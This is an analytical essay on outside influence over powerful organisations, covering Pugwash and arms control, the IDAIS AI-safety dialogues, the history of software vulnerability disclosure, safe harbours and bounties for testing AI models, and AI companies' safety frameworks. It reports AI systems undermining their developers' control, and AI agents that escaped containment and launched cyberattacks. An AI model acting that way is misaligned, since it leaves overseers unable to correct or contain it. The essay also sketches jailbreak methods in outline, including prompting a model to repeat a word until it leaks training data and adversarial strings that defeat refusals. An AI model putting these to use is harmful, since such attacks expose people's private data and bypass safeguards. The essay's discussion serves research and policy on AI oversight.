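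By the time official negotiations began in 1969, Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. They wanted a success in arms control, and they may have concluded that their defences would never work. Rani thinks it about equally likely that they would have accepted limits for these reasons alone and that the scientists' warnings were crucial. That gives the scientists at best an even chance of having made the difference, and a lower one if American officials could have persuaded the leaders without them. Rani still treats the treaty as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. When a commenter worried that Rani had picked the case because it was a success, Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much such talks can achieve at best, not what they usually achieve.

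The treaty itself may have mattered less than its reputation suggests. It allowed each country two defended sites, later cut to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Rani thinks it improved relations but did little to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972.

### Suspicion in Moscow and Washington

The Communist Party controlled who could attend Pugwash meetings from the Soviet Union and expected them to promote its foreign policy. Fabian Lüscher, who studied the papers of the Soviet Pugwash committee for Kraft and Sachse's book, found that delegates had to repeat enough of the official line to keep the party's support while convincing Westerners that they could think for themselves. According to Evangelista, the Soviet foreign ministry at first preferred openly pro-communist peace organisations, but Khrushchev overruled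 it. Leo Szilard, whose petition had failed to stop the bombing of Japan, had persuaded him that Pugwash was worth supporting.

State control may even have helped ideas reach the Soviet leadership. Evangelista suggests that a KGB agent who attended could have reported the discussions of missile defence directly to the leaders.

American participants were under pressure too. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee portrayed Pugwash as a communist front. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused a request for the presidential greeting that earlier conferences had received. The physicist Bernard Feld admitted that at the next conference he took "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than usual, because he felt people in Washington were treating it as a test. China stopped sending scientists after 1960 and resumed only in 1985, so Pugwash lost most of its contact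 with the next country to test a nuclear weapon.

Historians who use the archives have learned a great deal about how Pugwash survived these pressures, but much less about what it achieved. Evangelista remarks that many chapters in Kraft and Sachse's book barely discuss Pugwash's effect on war and peace. He also denies that Pugwash was an epistemic community, because its scientists disagreed about how many inspections a test ban needed and whether missile defence could work. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, lists the privacy of the conferences and Pugwash's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. According to a summary on the EA Forum, the review nevertheless found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key role in both treaties. That conclusion seems too generous, at least for the test ban.

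### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The AI scientists' meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, convened the first with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum hosts the meetings with local partners. Gardels compares the meetings directly to Pugwash in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In their Beijing statement, the scientists recalled that Cold War cooperation had helped avert nuclear catastrophe.

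| Meeting | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, conduct cyberattacks or help build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | An international safety body; proof from developers that their systems will not cross these red lines; safety funds that grow to a third of AI research spending |
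| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Recognition by states that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse threaten them all |

Most of these details come from International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* covers the London meeting. The scientists also presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and company executives at meetings in Beijing and Shanghai. Pugwash participants preferred to report quietly, whereas IDAIS publishes its statements and the signatories' names. Outsiders can hold companies to the published statements, but publication may also discourage participants from trying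 out ideas their governments dislike.

Between 19 and 32 people signed each of the first four statements. Most were academics or worked at research institutes. The signers from companies included ByteDance's head of research, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

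### Looking for effects

Zhipu is the company that the dialogues most plausibly influenced. Two months after Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu became the only Chinese company to join the safety commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul. But the British and South Korean governments organised those commitments and obtained them from fifteen other companies as well. Zhipu also missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework, so it had declared the norm without writing it into policy.

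In Venice, however, the influence seems to have run from companies to scientists. The scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model would need stricter testing, and said they were building on voluntary commitments companies had already made.

The scientists' red lines have fared badly. Sixteen months after proposing a ban on AI that deceives its creators, they wrote in Shanghai that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their developers' efforts at control. They had also asked for a ban on AI that improves itself autonomously, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the company now directs its research towards self-improving AI.

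In China the links are closer but no easier to interpret. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that deals with foreign safety institutes. According to Tsinghua University, its founders include the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, and several other institutions whose staff signed IDAIS statements. The dialogues may have encouraged these institutions to form the network, but as leading centres of Chinese AI research, they would probably have joined any such body. Chinese leaders also have other advisers. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there about losing control of AI that improves itself. He had signed none of the first four IDAIS statements.

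### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, under which each government would warn the other of sufficiently serious AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). He left chip export controls out of the discussion. President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up the channel and begin a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

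The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). On 10 November Bessent described the channel as a plan, and two days later EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing it. They also plan to exchange methods of testing advanced models. So far the two governments have declared a norm of warning each other, but nobody knows whether either would follow it if the news were embarrassing.

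In Venice the scientists had recommended something similar: that experts and safety authorities set up incident reporting and contingency plans. But they wanted an international body that would also make states register models and audit developers, while the channel only links two governments. Washington and Moscow set up a nuclear hotline in 1963, so Bessent's staff could have had the idea without the AI scientists. No public account credits IDAIS, and Bessent said President Trump directed the dialogue on superintelligence.

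Bengio did address the UN Security Council that week, but he published the speech on 23 September, three days after Bessent made his proposal. In it he described AI agents that had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks in recent months. These incidents are a more plausible cause of the proposal than the dialogues, although years of warnings from scientists may have helped officials see such incidents as a danger to both countries.

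### Who can act on the scientists' advice

In the 1960s, governments owned the weapons that Pugwash discussed. If Brezhnev accepted a limit on missile defence, Soviet engineers had to stop building it. Private companies own the most advanced AI models, so the US government may learn of an accident only if the company reports it, and until then it cannot warn Beijing. A treaty between the two governments would also need laws to make companies obey it.

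Rani's study suggests that whatever effect Pugwash had came from its access to leaders. Some of IDAIS's Chinese participants have such access, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Most of the Western participants are professors who can get a hearing at the United Nations but do not advise the White House or run a company. Bowman works at Anthropic, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decides when to train the next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei applauds the incident channel and wants more coordination on safety, but he also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China.

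The AI scientists are also asking for a bigger sacrifice. Soviet leaders gave up a defence they may already have stopped believing in, while companies and governments expect advanced AI to bring them enormous profits and military power. Scientists may have more success with narrower requests that require little sacrifice from either side, such as sharing methods for detecting an attack by rogue AI agents.

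The same scientists have begun to involve the companies more directly. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes a separate scientific exchange held in Singapore in May 2026. The steering committee included all four of IDAIS's founders and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Meserole can tell the Forum's members what the scientists think, but like everyone else on the committee, he took part in a personal capacity and could not commit a company to anything.

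## Publishing flaws on a deadline: open-source security and reports of AI model flaws

People with no authority over a company can still put pressure on it if they know something it would rather keep quiet. In the 1990s many software makers ignored strangers who reported security flaws in their products, and some threatened to sue. Hobbyists began to change this by publishing flaws whether or not the makers agreed. Most large makers now invite such reports, many pay for them, and they expect the finder to publish after about 90 days. Since 2024 AI researchers have tried to establish a similar practice for flaws in models, and several companies have adopted parts of it.

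### Bugtraq and the campaign against Microsoft

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the software's owner has not allowed, such as reading other people's passwords. In 1988, after a student's program spread out of control and disabled thousands of computers, the US Defense Department's research agency set up a team called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT reported vulnerabilities privately to software makers and published a short advisory once a fix was ready, so a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for as long as it liked.

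In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a vulnerability in full. The first archived post was about a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician in Florida replied that the post gave him the information he wanted "without a bunch of legal noise", according to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*. Both hackers and NASA staff posted to the list.

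Supporters called this practice full disclosure. Their case, published by USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, was that whoever finds a flaw should assume somebody else has found it or soon will, so the people who run computers are better off knowing about it even when no patch exists. Opponents said publishing flaws helped attackers and amounted to extortion. At the Black Hat conference, the security engineer Marcus Ranum urged his colleagues to keep flaws secret and stop writing tools that exploited them, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

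Microsoft attracted the most hostility. In 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as secure. The company denied that this was a security flaw. Hacker groups answered with better password crackers, mocking posts, and a program called Back Orifice that let an attacker take over a Windows computer with little effort. In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired some of its former critics.

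Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers much of the credit. But two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through Microsoft's server software in the months before Gates's announcement, and the research firm Gartner had advised customers to consider switching to other products. Microsoft probably acted when it did because of the worms, though the hackers had more influence on the changes it made. For example, Window Snyder, whom Microsoft recruited from the Boston hacker scene, started a conference that brought outside hackers to the company.

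### Rules for finders, and lawsuits

In 2000 a hacker who went by Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, one of the first written policies for disclosing software flaws. Software makers had been complaining that "we were never given a chance", according to Duo. RFPolicy gave a maker five working days to answer a report. If the maker answered and kept the finder informed, the finder would delay publishing the flaw while the maker worked on a fix. Otherwise the finder would publish it. The same year CERT began to publish flaws after 45 days, whether or not they had been patched.

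Microsoft and other software makers preferred "responsible disclosure", in which the maker chose when a flaw was published. The name implied that anyone who published earlier was irresponsible, and in 2010 Microsoft switched to "coordinated disclosure".

Some companies still sued researchers who published flaws. In 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show a conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used, but it had workers tear his slides out of the conference book. Lynn resigned from his job and gave the talk anyway, and Cisco and his former employer sued him. The US Department of Justice announced only in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research, after years of campaigning by the security community, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to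 support 'good faith' AI research*.

Other companies paid people to report flaws. In 1995 Netscape offered rewards, known as bug bounties, for flaws found in its browser. Mozilla followed in 2004, Google in 2010 and Microsoft in 2013. International standards on handling reports and disclosing flaws appeared in 2013 and 2014. The law explains little of this, because the European Union did not pass a general law requiring makers of digital products to have a disclosure policy until 2024, and that requirement is due to apply only from the end of 2027.

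### Why a deadline works

A person who finds a software flaw holds details that the maker fears will become public before it has a patch. Attackers may use them against the maker's customers, and investors may lose confidence. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, found that a maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when a vulnerability became public, and by more if no patch was available.

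Suppose a quick fix would cost a maker $200,000 in engineers' time, and the maker expects to lose $2 million if the flaw becomes public before it is fixed. If the maker is certain the finder will stay quiet, it saves money by waiting. Once it puts the chance of publication above 10%, a quick fix is cheaper.

The maker may doubt that the finder will publish an unpatched flaw, because doing so would endanger the maker's customers, whom she presumably wants to protect. The maker can therefore ask for another month and expect to get it. Stating a fixed deadline in her first message makes it more awkward for the finder to give way. She has a stronger reason to hold firm if she expects to report hundreds more flaws, since a maker that gets one extension will ask for another.

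Google put this into practice in 2014 with Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. A maker has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that people can install the patch. Otherwise, the team publishes at the deadline. In early 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft complained publicly, and Google added a 14-day grace period for makers with a patch on the way but kept the deadline. By July 2025 the team had made 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page the team keeps up to date.

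Project Zero also benefited from belonging to Google. A vendor could frighten a hobbyist with a lawyer's letter, but not one of the richest companies in the world. Google had commercial reasons to run the team, since its own products depend on other companies' software and publishing its rivals' flaws does it no harm in the market. But it also applied the rule to its own products, which accounted for about one in six of the flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021.

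The policy's drawback is that Project Zero has published 95 flaws for which users had no patch. The team argues that this helped attackers very little. A typical report covers one of several flaws that an attacker must combine, and anyone able to do the rest of the work could usually have found another flaw to use.

### Whether publicity speeds up patches

The best-known measurement of how disclosure affects patching comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT and the security firm SecurityFocus and found that disclosure made a software maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a maker has a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, the average wait is 100 days, and raising that chance to 2.5% shortens the wait to 40.

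Arora and colleagues' estimate that publicity speeds up patches is more trustworthy than a simple plot of their data because it allows for differences in severity, though they could not choose at random which flaws were made public. In the plot, from Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, flaws that finders had made public went unpatched for longer than flaws they had reported only to the maker. But if finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fix dangerous flaws first, the plot would look like this even if publicity sped up every patch.

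Before Project Zero, Google's researchers spent more than a decade reporting flaws and letting the makers choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. From February 2015 to July 2025, makers fixed 96.9% of Project Zero's reports within the deadline or the grace period. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, also gave the average number of days to a fix:

| Maker | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
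|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |
| Linux | 32 | 22 | 15 |
| All others | 63 | 54 | 29 |
| Average | 67 | 54 | 52 |

The improvement does not come from Project Zero sending fewer reports to slow makers, since the 2021 average would have been 53 days even if each maker's share of the reports had stayed as it was in 2019. But about two-thirds of the fall comes from the "all others" row, where the makers change from year to year, and Schoen warns that the team may have picked different targets. The deadline was already in force in 2019, so the table cannot show what happens without one.

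Google Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers have prioritized its reports over those that came without a deadline. To that extent, the deadline sped up fixes for Project Zero's reports by delaying fixes for other people's, and a flaw reported by an unknown student may have waited longer. The team argues that more finders should set deadlines, which would make it harder for a maker to favour one of them.

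### Heartbleed and XZ Utils

A deadline works only if someone has time to meet it. Volunteers write much of the software that companies rely on, and they have no share price to protect or staff to reassign.

When the Heartbleed flaw became public in April 2014, OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic for a large part of the web, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. The flaw let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. It had been in the software for two years before researchers at Google and at Codenomicon, a Finnish company, found it independently within weeks of each other. Bugtraq users had warned about this situation, in which two people know about the same flaw and neither knows about the other.

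Within weeks, large technology companies pledged nearly $4 million through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The money paid for two more full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. It went mainly to a few projects whose importance had become obvious, and thousands of others stayed as they were.

One of these was XZ Utils, a compression tool that Lasse Collin maintained unpaid. From 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements, while other accounts, probably belonging to the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should hand over control. Collin told them that he had been struggling with his mental health and that XZ was a hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and in early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let the attackers into a huge number of servers. Andres Freund,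 a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long and traced the delay to XZ before the main Linux distributions had added those versions to their stable releases.

Coordinated disclosure normally begins with a private message to the maintainer, but here that would have alerted the attacker, so Freund told the Linux distributions' security teams instead and published the next day. Afterwards, open-source foundations warned other maintainers about strangers who press for control. Some distributions began to build XZ from its public source code, because part of the backdoor existed only in the packaged release files. Maintainers' workload and pay changed much less. In September 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reported that many projects still had no reliable funding for upkeep.

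### A flood of reports from AI

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a tool for transferring data that has billions of installations. During 2025 its small group of maintainers received more and more security reports that people had generated with AI models and not checked. His slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), show one in which the AI had made up the faulty function, the crash and the record of the crash. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they opened new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the start of February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports.

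Then the reports got better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that since March reports had been arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Maintainers still had to investigate six or seven reports to find one vulnerability, and each report took hours or days. He quotes an example from Contrast Security in his slides: an AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000.

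AI also weakened the reason for keeping reports private. If attackers looking for a particular flaw would take 1,000 days on average to find it, the chance that they find it during a 90-day embargo is 1 − e^(−90/1000), or 9%. If AI tools reduce the average to 60 days, the chance rises to 78%, and the embargo mostly hides the flaw from people who could have protected themselves. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, drew this conclusion from experience. He used to lead security for the Go programming language and taught new colleagues that they owed finders a prompt reply and credit in return for rare insight and confidentiality. He now thinks that anyone with a language model, including attackers, can get the insight, and that the scarce resource is the time to work out which reports are real.

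On 26 October 2026, curl began asking people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, keeping only serious ones private. More than 90% of recent reports had fallen below that level. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) said the flood of reports was the sole reason for the change, but he also expected outsiders to help assess and describe the flaws. For minor flaws, the change is a return to something like Bugtraq in 1993.

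AI companies now find and report flaws themselves. At curl's request, Anthropic's free scanning service examined curl's code, and on 5 November it sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Nine days later, Stenberg counted five as confirmed and almost all the others as ordinary bugs. Another 25 arrived in early December, and he put them off until after curl's next release. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft did more of the work before contacting maintainers, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Volunteers are also using AI to write fixes, and curl will have merged code from more people in 2026 than in any earlier year, according to Stenberg's update of 5 December.

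### A safe harbour for people who test AI models

In 2024 people who tested AI models without an invitation were in much the same position as hackers in the 1990s. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the leading companies' terms of service forbade most of the tests that would reveal a model's worst behaviour, such as getting it to ignore its safety rules. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Most of these cases are anonymous, but in one, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who showed that its image generator copied existing work.

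More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting a call for AI companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules, which would usually keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend these researchers' accounts, or would at least offer a transparent appeal. Several companies already protected people who looked for ordinary security holes. But Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company couldn't rely on its protection.

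After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. This is unusually direct evidence that outsiders changed a company's policy, though the new wording left some doubt about what it covered.

In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposing a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a centre that would pass each report to every company it affected. In 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne says a company that adopts it agrees not to sue researchers, to waive some of its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. CyberScoop named no frontier AI company that had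 adopted it, and noted that Anthropic's policy asks people who find a flaw not to tell anyone about it without notice from the company. Anthropic says it only wants to coordinate the timing of disclosure.

Companies have been readier to offer money:

| Company | Safe harbour in March 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues | Model behaviour it has offered to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some research on model safety | Agents that attackers can hijack or that cause other serious harm (2026); jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards |
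| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests (from 2024, by invitation) |
| Google | None listed | Hijacked AI products that leak data or take harmful actions (2025) |
| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | Leaks of private training data |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from the public bounty it opened in March 2026, and Google asks people to submit them as feedback. In July OpenAI turned its biological bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the companies' programmes too narrow. The programmes also cost the companies little, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would tolerate an outsider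 who published a serious flaw in the week of a launch.

### Why model flaws don't fit the pattern

In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes began to print passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The team reported this to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, as they would have for a software flaw. OpenAI blocked the trick, but the model had still memorised the data, and another prompt might bring it out. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but nobody knows which of a model's billions of numbers to change to fix a flaw like this one. Retraining the model is expensive and may not work.

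The same flaw can also affect several companies. Another team that year used freely downloadable models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made the models answer forbidden requests. The strings also worked, to varying degrees, on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude. Whoever finds such a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and the slowest company may want more time than the others. Security researchers faced a similar problem with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors, and Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days. If people have already downloaded a model, its developer can't make them install a fix.

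Companies and finders also lack an agreed test of whether a model flaw is fixed. A patched program usually blocks the same attack every time, but an attack on a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an attack fails 20 times in a row after a fix, we can be about 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. It would take about 30,000 failures in a row to be equally confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, and a slightly reworded attack might still work.

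OpenAI partly avoids this problem by accepting reports of hijacked agents only when the attack works at least half the time, which spares its staff from investigating flukes. But an attack that works 40% of the time earns the finder nothing, even though an attacker who tries it three times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

Finders have less leverage over AI companies, too. Lynn could take a Cisco router apart on his own desk, but someone who studies a closed model needs an account that the company can cancel. Publishing another jailbreak does the company little damage because everyone already knows jailbreaks exist. A jailbreak that produced working instructions for a biological weapon would alarm the company much more, but publishing it would endanger the public, who could not protect themselves by installing a patch. The company knows that a responsible finder would not publish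 it even after a 90-day deadline passed. OpenAI required participants in its first biological bounties to sign non-disclosure agreements, which is sensible given the danger but leaves the company free to fix such flaws at its own pace, as software makers were when finders told only CERT.

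## Drafting the companies' own safety policies

Outsiders can also write a rule and persuade a company to adopt it. In 2023 a small non-profit called ARC Evals, now METR, proposed that AI companies decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle without stronger protections, and stop if those protections weren't ready. Twelve companies have since published such policies, and California, New York and the European Union have written the practice into their rules. But Anthropic, the first company to promise to stop, withdrew that promise in February 2026.

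### How a safety framework works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out what such a policy, now usually called a safety framework, should contain. Under such a policy, a company names a dangerous capability and the threshold at which its current protections would no longer be enough. It tests its models often enough to notice when one is getting close to that threshold. If a model crosses it before better protections are in place, the company stops making its models more capable until they are. Outsiders should be able to check that the company follows the policy, and the company shouldn't change the policy in a hurry.

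METR gave the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Before letting anyone use the model, even its own staff, the company has to be confident that the model won't give this help. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. The company must not deploy the model if it can't prevent misuse, and if it can't prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop building models with that ability.

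METR expected the policy to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Those who think catastrophe is near can support it because they expect it to force companies to stop soon, and those who think the fears are overblown can do so because they expect the tests to find nothing. This only works if the tests can show who is right, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new.

METR also suggested an escape clause. A company could continue its work if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe.

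### From a non-profit to three companies

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published the proposal, but Anthropic's own documents indicate that the idea came from outside the company. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that "inspired our approach". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

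Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It put its own models at ASL-2 and described the protections it would need at ASL-3, which a model would reach if it could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe or showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Anthropic promised to define each further level before its models reached the one below. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the protections in place. In a statement for the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

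The British government picked up the idea within weeks. It had asked the leading companies for their safety policies, which they published on 27 October 2023, just before an international summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* shows that by then ministers were recommending "responsible capability scaling" to the whole industry. Christiano sat on the advisory board of the government's AI taskforce, so the phrase could have reached the government through him.

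OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. In it, OpenAI acknowledged other organisations' Responsible Scaling Policies, but also described the framework as a way of keeping promises it had made to the White House in July. Its later documents credit other organisations more precisely. Footnotes in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) say that two kinds of internal report parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces the approach to the proposal "first introduced by METR". Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, a few days before governments and companies met in Seoul.

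The drafting of these policies is among the best-documented cases of the AI safety community influencing companies. Governments were already asking for safety policies in 2023, so the companies would probably have published something anyway, but it might have been general principles like those of 2017. The community gave them a specific format to copy, in which test results trigger protections.

People also carried the idea between organisations. Christiano joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, began advising the company on its safety policy about a year after the policy came out. He joined the staff in January 2025 to work mainly on that policy.

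### From Seoul to state law

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed ones. A later edition lists twelve companies' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. Six of the original signers, including Zhipu, Mistral and IBM, are not listed.

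Legislators then made parts of the practice compulsory:

| Agreement or law | What companies have to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish thresholds and protections; do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | None |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria; proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
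| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Publish a safety policy and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

Companies can ignore the EU code and show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

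Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research institute GovAI, that the frameworks have "served as a foundation" for all three sets of rules. California's history supports this. State senator Scott Wiener was discussing responsible scaling by the autumn of 2023. His first bill, SB 1047, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor vetoed it in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. Wiener's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, mainly requires companies to publish and follow policies that the leading ones already had. Karnofsky concludes more generally that legislators will much more readily require what companies already do than what no company does yet.

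So a company's voluntary practice can become a minimum for its competitors, but the law will also leave out whatever the leading companies find too costly. Karnofsky thinks no regulation has come close to requiring companies to pause. This is true of the two American laws. The European code forbids a signatory from going ahead when risks are unacceptable, but each company proposes its own definition of "acceptable".

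### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the passages the score is based on and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

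They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. This "peer ceiling" is 54%, so a company could score three times the median by adopting only commitments that competitors have already made.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 54% |
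| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The biggest gap is in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. No company reached 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many avoided firm commitments on the most important decisions, using phrases such as "may consider" in their policies on pausing.

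The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. Aviation developed its rules over decades and many crashes, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will fall short of them. They all worked at SaferAI. Its head, Siméon Campos, had called responsible scaling policies "risk management done wrong" in the title of a 2023 essay, which elifland (2023) lists in *Responsible Scaling Policies*. Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether this connection affected the results. The study covers only what companies have written, so it doesn't measure what they do.

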